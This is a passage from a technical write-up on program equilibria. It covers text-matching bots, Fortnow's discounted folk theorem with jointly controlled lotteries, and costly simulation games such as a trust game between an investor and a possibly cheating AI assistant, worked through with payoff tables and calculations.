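A player could also use a smaller check. For example, a program could cooperate if the opponent's first line contains an agreed phrase. This takes fewer steps than comparing whole files, and it still works if the rest of the code differs. But anyone can copy the phrase into a program that defects. In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants looked for such strings. Oesterheld recalls an earlier one whose winner, he thinks, contained the words that other programs looked for and defected anyway.

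Duclaux and colleagues prove that such checks can't sustain cooperation even when computing is free. Suppose that for any program and any action, each player can find a program that looks the same to the opponent and plays that action. Then the pure program equilibria produce exactly the pure Nash outcomes of the base game. For example, a program that looks only for a phrase can't distinguish a cooperator from a defector if both contain it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing has the same problem. If a program's behaviour is observed only on certain test inputs, its owner can make it do anything on the others.

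Comparing a random sample of characters works better. Suppose Alice can turn her copy of a text-comparing program into a defector by changing one character, and Bob's program compares a random third of the file. It misses the change two thirds of the time, when she gets 4, and catches it one third of the time, when she gets 1. Her average is 3, so she gains nothing by defecting. Removing her own check also changes the text, so it gives her a one-in-three chance of getting 0 instead of 3. That lowers her average by 1, far more than she saves by not running the check.

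At this price of running time, sampling saves two thirds of the cost of reading the file, which is only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of payoff for a file of 1,000 characters. That saving hardly seems worth leaving a player with no margin against defection.

A partial check can be as safe as a full one if it covers everything that determines the action. Suppose a language runs each file from the top, and the opening lines always end in an action. Nothing further down can change what the program does, so comparing the opening lines is enough. Players can then add comments below them without triggering a punishment.

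### Fast and slow copies

Text comparison also protects code that does nothing useful. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit SlowCliqueBot, which counts to a billion and then does what CliqueBot does, comparing the opponent's text with its own. The programs cooperate, and under discounting each player gets about 2.997. Alice would like to remove the counting, but her program would then be CliqueBot, whose text differs from Bob's. Both programs would defect, and she would get 1.

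Two CliqueBots are an equilibrium for the same reason, and so are two copies that count to any other number within the limit. With a count of 10¹², each player gets about 1.1, little more than from mutual defection, but still can't gain by switching alone. A price on running time makes the fast pair better for both players, but it doesn't rule out the slow pair. Rubinstein's tie-break doesn't rule it out either, because it favours the faster program only when payoffs are equal, and here a player who switches alone gets less.

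Both players would have to switch programs together. If they can talk beforehand, they have no reason to agree on the slow program. But if each just downloads the program everyone else already uses, they may be stuck with the slow one.

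## A folk theorem that survives discounting

CliqueBot survives a small penalty on running time because a player can't remove the comparison without changing the program's text. Fortnow uses the same idea to sustain almost every outcome that a folk theorem could cover, in nearly every two-player game without negative payoffs. The theorem first appeared in his 2008 working paper, and he published it in the proceedings of a conference at Stanford in July 2009.

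### What the theorem states

The base game has two players, finitely many actions and no negative payoffs. Players may randomise when they choose a program, but the program must be deterministic, so it always plays the same action against the same opponent. The target is a probability distribution D over pairs of actions, and the two actions may be correlated, as they would be if the players shared a coin toss.

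The theorem needs two conditions:

- D gives each player at least their floor, which is the most a player can get after deviating.
- Each player would get more than their floor from at least one pair of actions.

Then for every ε > 0 there is a δ < 1 such that the program game discounted by δ has a Nash equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff is within ε of what D would give them.

An analyst first chooses ε, which sets how close the payoffs must come to the target. This determines how lightly running time must be discounted, and a smaller ε generally needs a δ closer to 1. The proof fixes the programs, and so the number of steps they take, before it chooses δ. The same programs therefore stay in equilibrium at every larger δ below 1, so faster computers don't break the equilibrium.

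For a given game and ε, one δ is enough for all targets. We can choose a finite list of targets such that every target is within ε/2 of one on the list. Each listed target requires some δ to get within ε/2 of its own payoffs, and we use the largest of these.

The ε measures only how far the payoffs are from the target. Fortnow points out that the result is a true Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain anything by deviating. The payoffs miss the target for two reasons. There are uncountably many distributions but only countably many programs, so programs can't produce most distributions. The programs also take some time to run, which slightly reduces each player's payoff.

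### The two programs

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a text for each program, a length n, and a rule f that assigns a pair of actions to every string of n bits. Each player then privately picks n random bits and writes them into a marked place in their own program. Alice's program A works as follows, and Bob's program B does the same with the roles swapped.

```
1  Compare B's text with the agreed text, skipping Bob's n bits.
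2  If the texts differ:
3      Run B on the texts of A and B.
4      If B outputs an action b, play the action that gives Bob least against b.
5  If the texts match:
6      Read Bob's bits from B's text.
7      Combine them with Alice's bits by exclusive-or.
8      Play Alice's action in the pair that f assigns to the result.
```

When both players stick to the agreement, the programs never reach lines 3 and 4. They only make one text comparison and do some arithmetic on n bits. The simulation in line 3 could take a very long time, but it is part of a punishment that nobody carries out.

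The agreed texts for A and B have to refer to each other. Fortnow makes this easier by giving each program its own code as an input. He asks whether Kleene's recursion theorem, which shows how a program can obtain its own text, could replace that input. The players could also submit one file that contains both roles, as Tennenholtz's players do.

### One random choice from two private strings

Lines 6 to 8 let the programs correlate their actions without an outside coin. The following game from Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, shows why that is useful:

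| | Bob fights | Bob relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Alice relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The best outcome that treats both players equally is for a fair coin to decide which one relinquishes, giving each an average of 5. If they randomise independently, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish, so the best they can do is an average of 3.125 each, by relinquishing with probability 3/8.

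Exclusive-or compares two strings bit by bit and returns 0 where the bits are equal and 1 where they differ. One bit per player is enough here. If the result is 0, Alice fights and Bob relinquishes, and if it is 1, they swap roles. If Alice picks her bit with a fair coin, Bob's bit equals hers half the time whichever bit he picks, so he can't change the odds.

The same holds for longer strings. For any string Bob submits and any result x, exactly one of Alice's strings produces x, and she picks that string with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Bob therefore cannot make any result more likely than another.

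Kalai and colleagues call this a jointly controlled lottery and credit it to earlier work by Blum and by Aumann and Maschler. Their players submit numbers between 0 and 1 instead of bits, and the lottery uses the fractional part of the sum. Fortnow adapted their technique, though his programs are otherwise quite different. Cooper and colleagues also get correlated outcomes, but by giving all programs access to a shared random sequence.

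To use the lottery for a target D, the players round D's probabilities to multiples of 2⁻ⁿ and let f assign each pair of actions its rounded share of the strings. In a game with four pairs of actions and payoffs between 0 and 4, rounding changes an expected payoff by at most 16/2ⁿ. Fifteen bits keep the error below 0.0005, and each further bit halves the bound. Extra precision adds very little to the running time, because the program can read the string as a number and compare it with a few thresholds, without needing a list of 2ⁿ entries.

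The lottery works only if neither player knows the other's bits when submitting. If Alice published her program first, Bob would pick the bit that makes him fight, and he would get 10. If both submit without seeing the other's program, Bob's program still reads Alice's bit when it runs, but his own bit is already fixed in its text. Kalai and colleagues describe a version on paper, in which each player puts a number in a sealed envelope.

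As long as Alice picks her string at random, every string gives Bob the same expected payoff, so he gains nothing by randomising. But if he always writes 0 and Alice finds out, she can write 0 too and get 10 while he gets nothing. Random bits protect him against this, but they need to be unbiased. If Alice's generator produces 1 with probability 0.6 and Bob knows it, he writes 0 and gets 6 on average instead of 5. Solan, Solan and Solan (2020), in *Jointly controlled lotteries with biased coins*, study how to run such lotteries when the players have to use the coins they are given.

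### Why no deviation pays

The proof needs a target that gives each player strictly more than their floor, because the surplus has to cover the payoff lost to discounting while the programs compare texts. If D leaves a player exactly at the floor, Fortnow moves some probability to the pairs of actions that the players like best. This step has a small gap, because Alice's favourite pair may be bad for Bob. Some small change to D still works unless D leaves both players at their floors and no distribution gives both of them more.

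In that case the players don't need the programs above. Each has a safest action, the one with the best worst-case payoff, and these two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the base game with exactly the target payoffs. (If one player could gain by switching actions, the other player's safest action would still guarantee that other player's floor. Mixing in an action pair that the other player prefers would then lift both above their floors.) Two constant programs reach this equilibrium, so the theorem holds.

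Suppose the rounded target gives player i an expected payoff β_i, at least m above the floor, and the programs take t steps when the texts match. Player i then gets δ^t · β_i. If δ is close enough to 1, the loss, (1 − δ^t) · β_i, is less than m and at most ε/2 for both players. If rounding also changes each payoff by at most ε/2, both discounted payoffs are within ε of the target and above the floor.

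Bob can deviate in the following ways while Alice sticks to the agreement. (The argument for Alice is the same.)

- He keeps the text but picks his bits differently. The result of the exclusive-or is still uniformly random, so his expected base-game payoff doesn't change. Fortnow also needs the running time to be the same for every string. If the program read 0s faster than 1s, Bob would submit only 0s, so its author should make both take equally long.
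- He submits another program that halts with some action b. Alice's program runs it, finds b, and plays the action that gives Bob least against b. He gets at most his floor, even if his program saves all the time that the comparison takes.
- He submits a program that never halts, or one that outputs something other than an action. Under Fortnow's payoff rule he gets 0.
- He submits a program that simulates Alice's program to find out how it will punish him. Her program simulates his, which simulates hers, and so on without end. Neither program halts, so both players get 0.

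A payoff of 0 is never an improvement for Bob, because his equilibrium payoff is above his floor, and no floor is below 0 in a game without negative payoffs. Mixing several of these deviations doesn't help him either, since it gives him an average of their payoffs.

Bob's program can't outwait Alice's, because hers has no time limit. Suppose his program simulates hers for a million steps, stops the simulation, and plays an action. His program then halts, so her simulation of it also halts, and her program responds to his action.

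If one program halts and the other doesn't, the owner of the program that halts gets the best payoff its action could bring. Bob would therefore profit if he could make Alice's program hang while his own finished. He can't, because her program runs exactly the computation that his performs, so either both finish or neither does.

### How low the floor is

The construction determines the floor. Alice's program learns Bob's action before choosing its own, so Bob gets the worst payoff that his action allows. The best he can do is to pick the action whose worst payoff is highest. This is his pure maximin value:

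max over Bob's actions b of (min over Alice's actions a of u_B(a, b)).

The working paper defines these utilities incorrectly. It gives a "pure minimax utility" for player 1 and a "pure maximin utility" for player 2, but both formulas take the maximum over the player's own actions and then the minimum over the opponent's, and both use the other player's payoffs. The theorem then refers to the pure maximin, while the proof and the abstract refer to the pure minimax. The programs make clear that the pure maximin is correct, and reading "pure maximin" throughout repairs the text without changing the construction.

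The two quantities can be far apart. The table gives Alice's floor under each definition for the Prisoner's Dilemma, matching pennies, and the earlier game where two people want to meet at one of two places. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Alice gets 1 if the coins match, Bob gets 1 if they don't, and the other player gets 0.

| Floor | What the punisher knows | Prisoner's Dilemma | Matching pennies | Meeting game |
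|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure maximin | The deviator's action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax value | Only how the deviator randomises | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Pure minimax | Nothing, and the deviator sees the punisher's action | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Tennenholtz's folk theorem uses the minimax value. Fortnow's theorem would be weaker in this respect with the pure minimax as its floor. It would not cover any payoffs in matching pennies, because each player would need at least 1 and the two payoffs sum to only 1.

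The theorem covers much more with the pure maximin. When computing is free and programs can randomise, each player in matching pennies can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a coin, so an even split is the only possible equilibrium payoff. In Fortnow's game each player can guarantee only 0, so Alice can get about 0.9 while Bob gets about 0.1. With seven bits each, both programs show heads for 115 of the 128 possible results, and for the other 13 Alice's shows heads and Bob's shows tails. This gives Alice 0.898 and Bob 0.102 before discounting.

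Bob would like to show tails every time, but Alice's program would run his new program, find tails, and show tails too. He could also toss a coin and submit a program that always shows the result. Alice's program would read that program after the toss, so he would still get 0.

With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², discounting barely reduces the payoffs if the programs need only a few thousand steps. This pair of programs is an equilibrium at any positive δ, because a discounted positive payoff is still above 0. With an additive fee, however, Bob would stop checking once the fee for the comparison exceeded 0.102.

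The floor drops from 1/2 to 0 because Fortnow's programs can't randomise while they run, not because of discounting. If Bob's program could toss a coin during the run, Alice's simulation would use a different toss from the one that decides his move, and he could again secure 1/2.

Kalai and colleagues also use devices that output definite actions, but their floor stays at 1/2 because they require commitment to be voluntary. Each player can opt out and choose an action that the other player's device can't react to, so Bob can toss his coin in private. He can't do this in Fortnow's game, because the other program reads even a constant program. The floor in a real setting therefore depends on whether players can hide an action or a random draw from the other program.

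A lower floor allows outcomes that are bad for everyone, as well as more unequal splits. In the meeting game, f could send Alice and Bob to different places nine times out of ten and otherwise let them meet at a randomly chosen place. Each would get 0.15 on average. If Alice changed her program to go straight to either place, Bob's program would go to the other one.

Simulation also solves a problem with punishments that players write into their code. In matching pennies, a punisher who always shows heads is easy to beat. Kalai and colleagues note that choosing the punishment at random beforehand may not help, because the opponent's device can observe which punishment the player chose. They therefore exclude devices that react to this choice. Fortnow's programs instead punish by running the deviator's program and responding to it, so they contain no fixed punishment for the deviator to read.

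### A payoff lost at any price

The theorem's second condition requires that each player could get more than their floor. Fortnow shows why with the small game from the previous section, in which Alice chooses U or D, Bob chooses L or R, and the target payoffs are 1 for Alice and 3 for Bob.

Alice's floor is 1, because U always gives her 1. This is also the most she can ever get, so the condition fails.

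Suppose longer running time reduces a player's payoff, however slightly, and assume as before that constant programs are all equally fast and that any program that examines its opponent takes longer. Alice can submit the constant program for U and get 1 minus the smallest possible discount, which is the most any program can earn her. In equilibrium she therefore submits only constant programs, since any slower program would earn her less. Let p be the probability that she submits the one for U.

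- If p is positive, Bob's best program is the constant program for L. It gives him 5 instead of 4 against U and the same 1 against D. Against L, Alice gets 1 from U and 0 from D, so she always plays U. The payoffs are 1 and 5.
- If p is zero, Alice always plays D and Bob gets 1 whatever he does. He must always play R, because otherwise Alice would switch to U. The payoffs are 1 and 1.

When computing is free, Bob can get any payoff from 1 to 5 in equilibrium. With any positive price, only 1 and 5 remain, apart from the tiny discount, so the price rules out more than the payoff of 3. Letting δ approach 1 doesn't bring back the payoffs in between, so a very small price isn't always a good approximation to a price of zero.

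Alice has no surplus to offset the time spent checking, but even a small one would be enough. If (U, L) gave her 1.01 instead of 1, alternating between (U, L) and (D, R) would give her 1.005 on average, while her floor would still be 1. At δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², she would accept about five billion steps of checking to keep the extra 0.005, and Bob could get his 3.

### Where the proof stops

The proof fails for negative payoffs because a player who would get less than 0 in equilibrium does better with a program that never halts. An additive fee removes this problem because the fee for a program that never halts is unlimited. The same two programs then form an equilibrium if the fee for the equilibrium computation is less than each player's surplus.

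Exact text matching makes these programs as fragile as CliqueBot, and a mismatch can leave the players worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob submit two versions of the agreed file that differ by a comment. Each program detects the mismatch and starts to simulate the other. Neither ever halts, so both players get 0, while two mismatched CliqueBots would defect at once and get 1 each. If one fixed action already holds the opponent to the floor, as defection does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is safer to program that action instead of a simulation.

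The theorem covers only two players, and Fortnow lists games with more players as an open question. He mentions that Peters and Szentes have similar results for more than two players, but their players submit logical formulas that can express things no computer can calculate, so it isn't obvious what running time would mean there.

Much of Fortnow's construction seems to carry over to three players. The exclusive-or of three strings is uniformly random if at least one player picks theirs at random, and two programs that both simulate the deviator can coordinate on the most harmful pair of responses. Kalai and colleagues say that their technique extends to any number of players in a similar way, if the punishers can correlate their actions. Programs can also identify the deviator by comparing texts. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which programs that only simulate each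 other can't always do this, because a player who defects in a simulation may be punishing someone else.

With three players, however, the second condition would have to be stricter than requiring that each could exceed their floor in some outcome. Alice and Bob might be dividing a fixed sum that just covers their two floors, so neither could pay for checking unless the other fell below their floor. Requiring that some distribution lift all the players above their floors at once avoids this problem.

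The two-player proof would still hold if players had separate discount rates, as in Fortnow and Santhanam, because whether a player keeps checking depends only on that player's own δ. The randomised programs that Fortnow and Santhanam allow would cause a problem for the proof, because the deviator could again toss a coin in private. Fortnow and Santhanam don't revisit the definitions of the floor. Neither does *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), which cites the theorem as background to a model in which players choose numerical parameters instead of programs and computing is free.

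## Paying to simulate the opponent

Equilibria in which players pay to simulate are usually mixed, because a simulation is worth its price only if the opponent's action varies. For a given price, we can calculate how often each player simulates or cheats, and how much of the gain from cooperation remains.

### One player simulates

Kovařík and colleagues study simulation games, which are ordinary two-player games with one extra action that lets Alice, but not Bob, simulate the other player. If she simulates, c is subtracted from her payoff, and she learns which action Bob will play and plays her best response to it. Bob can't tell whether she is simulating, so he can't behave well only when she simulates.

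In their trust game, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and Bob's company offers an AI assistant to manage the money. An honest assistant earns $50,000, which Alice and Bob split. If Bob has instructed it to cheat, he takes all $150,000. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, Alice's first:

| | Bob is honest | Bob cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts him | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
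| Alice simulates | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium, because Bob would always cheat if there were any chance that she trusted him. With that row, there is another equilibrium, in which Alice mixes between trusting and simulating and Bob mixes between honesty and cheating, each with probabilities that make the other indifferent.

- An honest Bob gets 25 whether Alice trusts him or simulates. If he cheats, he gets 150 when she trusts him and nothing when she simulates. The two are equal on average if she trusts him blindly 25/150, or 1/6, of the time and simulates the other 5/6.
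- If Bob cheats with probability p, blind trust costs Alice an average of 100p that she would have saved by simulating. Simulating costs her c. She is indifferent if p = c/100.
- Alice's average payoff is 25(1 − p) − 100p, which equals 25 − 1.25c. Bob's is 25.

| Fee c | Bob cheats | Alice simulates | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
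| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 20 | 20% | 5/6 | 0 | 25 |

Kovařík and colleagues work out the case in the second row and also find that Alice gains $16,250. That is $8,750 less than she would get from an honest Bob without paying the fee. About $5,830 of the difference comes from the fee, which she pays five times in six. The rest comes from Bob's cheating, half of it from profit she misses when she catches him and walks out, and half from what she loses when she trusts him without simulating him and he robs her.

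The information from simulating Bob is worth most to Alice when he cheats 20% of the time, and even then it is worth only 20. At a fee of 20 she therefore gains nothing by simulating him, and above that she walks out. Kovařík and colleagues give a general upper limit on the fee a player will pay, which is the difference between the best payoff the player could get and the payoff the player can guarantee. Here that limit is 25, so it is correct but not tight.

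The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks out, also remains at any positive fee. At a fee of 7, it requires Bob to cheat at least 72% of the time, so that Alice gains nothing by trusting or simulating. Simulation makes trust possible, but only a subsidy would make it certain. If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would do it every time, and Bob would always be honest.

### What a lower fee changes

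Alice simulates 5/6 of the time at every fee in the table, although one might expect her to simulate more often as the fee falls. Her mixture has to keep Bob indifferent, and his payoffs don't depend on her fee. A lower fee instead makes Bob cheat less often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in every simulation game. There is a finite list of fees at which the equilibria can change abruptly. Between two neighbouring fees on the list, each equilibrium continues with the simulator's strategy constant and the other player's strategy changing linearly with the fee.

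If the fee pays for running time, a faster computer would lower the fee and make Bob more honest without making Alice check him more. Bob gets 25 at any fee below 20, so he has a reason to make his assistant easy enough to test that the fee falls below 20. Making it even easier to test would benefit Alice but not Bob.

Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation with a low fee helps both players whenever the only obstacle is lack of trust in the simulated player. More precisely, suppose both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the base game if Bob could commit to an action in advance. Then, if the fee is low enough and a mild condition on ties holds, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the base game.

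In other games, simulation can do harm. One of their examples has these payoffs, Alice's first:

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Bob prefers L in both rows, so without simulation he plays L, Alice plays D, and she gets 2. If Alice can simulate Bob for a small fee c, there is a second equilibrium. Bob plays L with probability c/2 and R otherwise, and Alice plays U half the time and simulates the other half. She gets 1 − c/2 and Bob gets 2. Alice is worse off in this equilibrium than without simulation, even though simulating is optional.

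Cheap simulation can hurt both players when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose Alice proposes a joint business to Bob that would earn each of them 100. Bob would keep his share in an account with a random four-letter password. If Alice guesses the password, she gets 200 and Bob gets −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail and gets −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, she doesn't try, so Bob accepts. But if she can simulate his choice of password, stealing the money gains her an extra 100 before the fee for simulating. If the fee is less than 100, she would pay it and steal the money, so Bob turns the business down and the honest equilibrium doesn't survive.

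Sometimes an intermediate fee is best. Kovařík and colleagues give an example that combines the joint business with a guessing game that Bob nearly always wins, taking 150 from Alice. Alice decides whether to play, and Bob chooses which of the two games they play. If simulation is impossible, Alice stays away because Bob would choose the guessing game. If it is free, Bob stays away because Alice would win the guessing game and would also steal the password.

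At a fee of 101, simulating isn't worth it for the password alone, but it still protects Alice from the guessing game. She simulates a quarter of the time, and Bob chooses the guessing game 1 time in 200. (The paper's appendix gives 1 in 400, but its payoffs imply 1 in 200.) Alice gets almost 99 and Bob gets 75. The same calculation gives an equilibrium of this kind for any fee from 100 to 180.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation helps is computationally hard for arbitrary games. It is much easier for games without coincidental ties between payoffs. In these games, if the fee is low enough, each player uses at most two actions in any equilibrium, and a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

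### Opponents that randomise

So far, simulation has revealed the exact action Bob will play, even if his program chooses it at random. This requires Alice to reproduce the program's random numbers. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where she can't, so she learns only the probability of each action. For example, if Bob's program plays each action in rock-paper-scissors a third of the time, knowing this doesn't help Alice, whereas predicting the random numbers would let her win every game.

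Their trust game has slightly different payoffs. Each player gets 20 if Bob is honest, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100 if he cheats, and simulating Bob's program costs Alice 2. Suppose Bob is about to submit a program that is always honest. He would do better with one that is honest 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after seeing the probabilities. Alice needs 85% honesty to earn back her fee. But once she has paid, the fee no longer affects her choice, and she trusts any program that is honest at least 83.3% of the time (100/120). Bob therefore lowers his honesty to 83.3%, where trusting him gives Alice nothing on average. She then has no reason to pay for the simulation, and they return to the equilibrium in which she walks out.

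The paper proves that learning the probabilities doesn't help in any game where Bob's program sees Alice's choice before it acts. It can help if she has something between full trust and none, and Bob's program can't tell which she has chosen:

| | Alice trusts him fully | Alice trusts him partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is honest | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Bob cheats | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

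Alice switches from full to partial trust if she simulates Bob's program and finds that it is honest less than 75/85 (88.2%) of the time. Bob's average payoff would then fall from about 29 to about 12, so he sets the rate at 88.2%. At that rate Alice gets 5.9 on average, enough to cover a fee of 2.

In equilibrium, with probability 8%, Bob submits a program that always cheats, and otherwise he submits the 88.2% program. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts him partially. She gets about 3.4 and Bob gets about 17.2. The probability that Bob submits the cheating program is c/25, so it falls as the fee c falls, as his cheating did in the original trust game.

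Unpredictable randomness can be an advantage. In the password example, Alice would learn only that Bob picks his password at random, so she couldn't steal anything. This is one of the paper's cases in which a weaker simulation is better for both players.

### Programs that simulate each other

One-sided simulation doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Alice's best response is to defect whatever she learns about Bob. In a program game, however, she can submit a program that copies Bob's action, even when defecting would give her a higher payoff. Bob then has a reason to cooperate.

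Oesterheld's simulation-based program does this. Cooper and colleagues call it εGroundedFairBot, where ε is the small probability that it cooperates without running its opponent.

When two copies meet, Alice's program usually runs Bob's, which usually runs Alice's, and so on until one of the nested copies cooperates without running its opponent. All the copies above it then cooperate too. The chain has exactly k nested calls with probability ε(1 − ε)^k, so its average length is (1 − ε)/ε, as Filan and Oesterheld calculate in their interview. With ε = 0.01, the average is 99 calls. Half of runs take fewer than 70, but about one in a hundred takes more than 458.

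The whole chain counts toward Alice's running time because it all runs inside her program. If each call takes 10,000 steps, the average chain takes about a million, which reduces her payoff by a millionth at δ = 1 − 10⁻¹².

The players can shorten the chain by choosing a larger ε. Suppose Alice submits a program that cooperates with probability p, and Bob submits εGroundedFairBot. With the payoffs used here, she gets

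1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

This is highest at p = 1 as long as ε is below 2/3. When computing is free, two copies with ε = 1/2 are therefore an equilibrium, and they make one nested call on average. But each copy would also cooperate with DefectBot half the time, so DefectBot would earn 2.5 on average and the copy 0.5. With ε = 0.01, DefectBot would average 1.03 and the copy 0.99. A smaller ε gives more protection against defectors but takes more running time.

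No choice of ε makes the pair an equilibrium when running time has a price, because Alice can still switch to CooperateBot and be sure of Bob's cooperation.

### Three or more players

With three players, the obvious extension is for each program to run both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each call then leads to 2(1 − ε) new calls on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues show that in that case the process halts with a probability of at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% when ε = 0.01. At ε = 1/2 the process always halts, but the expected number of calls is infinite.

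In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives every player 1 and each defector keeps 2, a program needs to simulate only one randomly chosen opponent and copy its move, so the calls again form a single chain. Cooper and colleagues show that three such programs are an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3 when computing is free. This doesn't work in games where the players have to find out who defected first.

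Their general solution makes all the simulations end together. Every program receives the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. In a game with n players, each program works as follows:

1. Find the first number in the sequence that is below ε, and let T be how many numbers come before it.
2. If T is 0, play an opening action.
3. Otherwise, run all n programs, including this one, on the sequence with its first number removed. Do the same with the first two numbers removed, and so on up to T.
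4. Treat the results as the history of a repeated game, and choose an action based on that history.

If all the programs use the same ε, removing one number from the sequence lowers T by 1, so every simulation is shallower than the program that started it, and they all stop at the same number. Each program also receives the full history instead of a single action. This lets the programs sustain any correlated outcome that gives every player more than their minimax value, if computing is free and ε is small enough.

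The number of calls is enormous, however. Let R(T) be the number of program runs at depth T, counting the outermost one. A program at depth T runs n programs at every smaller depth, so

R(T) = 1 + n · (R(0) + R(1) + … + R(T − 1)), with R(0) = 1.

Each extra level multiplies the number of runs by n + 1, so R(T) = (n + 1)^T. For example, three players and T = 2 give 16 runs: the outermost program, the three programs it starts at depth 1, the three it starts at depth 0, and the three more that each program at depth 1 starts.

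T equals t with probability ε(1 − ε)^t, so the expected number of runs is the sum of ε · ((1 − ε)(n + 1))^t over all t. This sum is infinite unless ε is greater than n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two players and 3/4 for three. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs have an ε below 1/2. They use a lower bound of 2^T calls, which also covers programs with different values of ε. When all programs use the same ε, the expected number of runs is also infinite for larger values, up to and including n/(n + 1).

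An additive fee would be infinite in expectation, so no finite payoff could offset it. Discounting limits the loss, but it is still severe. With three players and ε = 0.01, T is at least 20 in 82% of cases, and the program then makes at least 4²⁰ runs, or about 1.1 × 10¹². Even if each run took one step, players with δ = 1 − 10⁻¹² would keep only about 18% of their payoff on average.

Nearly all of these runs repeat earlier ones. At depth T, there are only n programs and T shortened sequences to run them on, so at most nT calls are different. If the computer stores each result and reuses it, the expected number of calls falls to n(1 − ε)/ε, which is 297 for three players and ε = 0.01. Nested calls also need access to the stored results, or each simulation would recompute them.

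Cooper and colleagues prove that with this technique, called memoization, the expected running time is finite. It grows no faster than a power of 1/ε if the rule that turns a history into an action is reasonably fast.

The players also need a shared random sequence. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player could write a random seed into their program, and the programs could combine the seeds by exclusive-or, much as Fortnow's programs combine their bits. A finite seed can produce only finitely many sequences, so the simulations have a maximum depth. A program that could detect it was at that depth could safely defect, because no other program could be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that with a long enough seed, finding that depth would take more computation than it is worth.

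Memoization makes the simulations affordable, but in a cooperative equilibrium a player can still avoid them by submitting CooperateBot.

### Mixing three programs

Simulation can survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma if some players defect. Suppose players may submit only CooperateBot, DefectBot, or a simulator that copies its opponent at a cost of c. The payoffs below are for the owner of the program on the left, ignoring the small probability ε.

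| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulator | 3 − c | 1 − c | 3 − c |

Let the shares of the three programs be x, y and z. They could describe one player's random choice or a population of players.

- CooperateBot gets 3(1 − y) on average.
- DefectBot gets 1 + 3x.
- The simulator gets 3(1 − y) + y − c.

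In an equilibrium that uses all three programs, each must have the same payoff. CooperateBot and the simulator do equally well when y = c. DefectBot matches them when x = 2/3 − c, which leaves the simulator a share of 1/3. Each program then gets 3(1 − c). This equilibrium exists for any c below 2/3.

At a simulation cost of c = 0.01, about 66% of players submit CooperateBot, 33% submit the simulator, 1% submit DefectBot, and each gets 2.97. With pure strategies, each would get 1. As in the trust game, the cost affects how much players cheat but not how much they simulate. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a simulator among DefectBots gets only 1 − c.

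When ε is 0.01, εGroundedFairBot makes about one call against a constant program but 99 against its own copy, so its cost isn't flat. The simulator's share is still 1/3, and the share of defectors equals the average cost, about 34 times the cost of one call. With 10,000 steps per call and δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², about one player in a million would defect.

This mixture isn't an equilibrium of the full program game. A program can do better than CooperateBot by comparing its opponent's text with CooperateBot's, defecting if they match, and cooperating otherwise. It earns the same as CooperateBot against DefectBot and the simulator, since it cooperates when simulated, but it earns 4 instead of 3 against CooperateBot. Its average gain is 2/3 − c, minus the cost of comparing a very short text. When c = 0.01, the gain is nearly 0.66.

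Adding the new program to the list doesn't solve the problem. If the text comparison costs less than a simulation, a similar mixture exists with the new program in CooperateBot's place. But a program that defects only against the new program would break that mixture.

Cooperators could try to hide by adding random comments to their code. An exploiter could then run its opponent against DefectBot and defect if the opponent cooperates. This is still worthwhile if the simulation costs less than 1/3.

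### Deterring attacks on CooperateBot

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives a reason to be careful about exploiting CooperateBot. Bob might choose at random from a sequence of programs that starts with CooperateBot, where each later program cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with the one before it. If Alice's program meets CooperateBot, it may be inside a simulation run by the next program in the sequence.

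If Alice defects against one program on the ladder, she gains 1 when she meets that program and loses 3 when she meets the one above. She has no reason to defect if each program is at least a third as likely as the one below it. The ladder therefore can't have a top, because she would lose nothing by defecting against the highest program. If Bob stops at each step with probability ε, the condition holds for ε up to 2/3, the same limit as for εGroundedFairBot.

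The ladder works only when computing is free. If Alice cooperates with every program on it, Bob gets the same base-game payoff from all of them, and CooperateBot is the cheapest to run. He would then submit only CooperateBot, and Alice could safely defect.

### Replacing the nested calls

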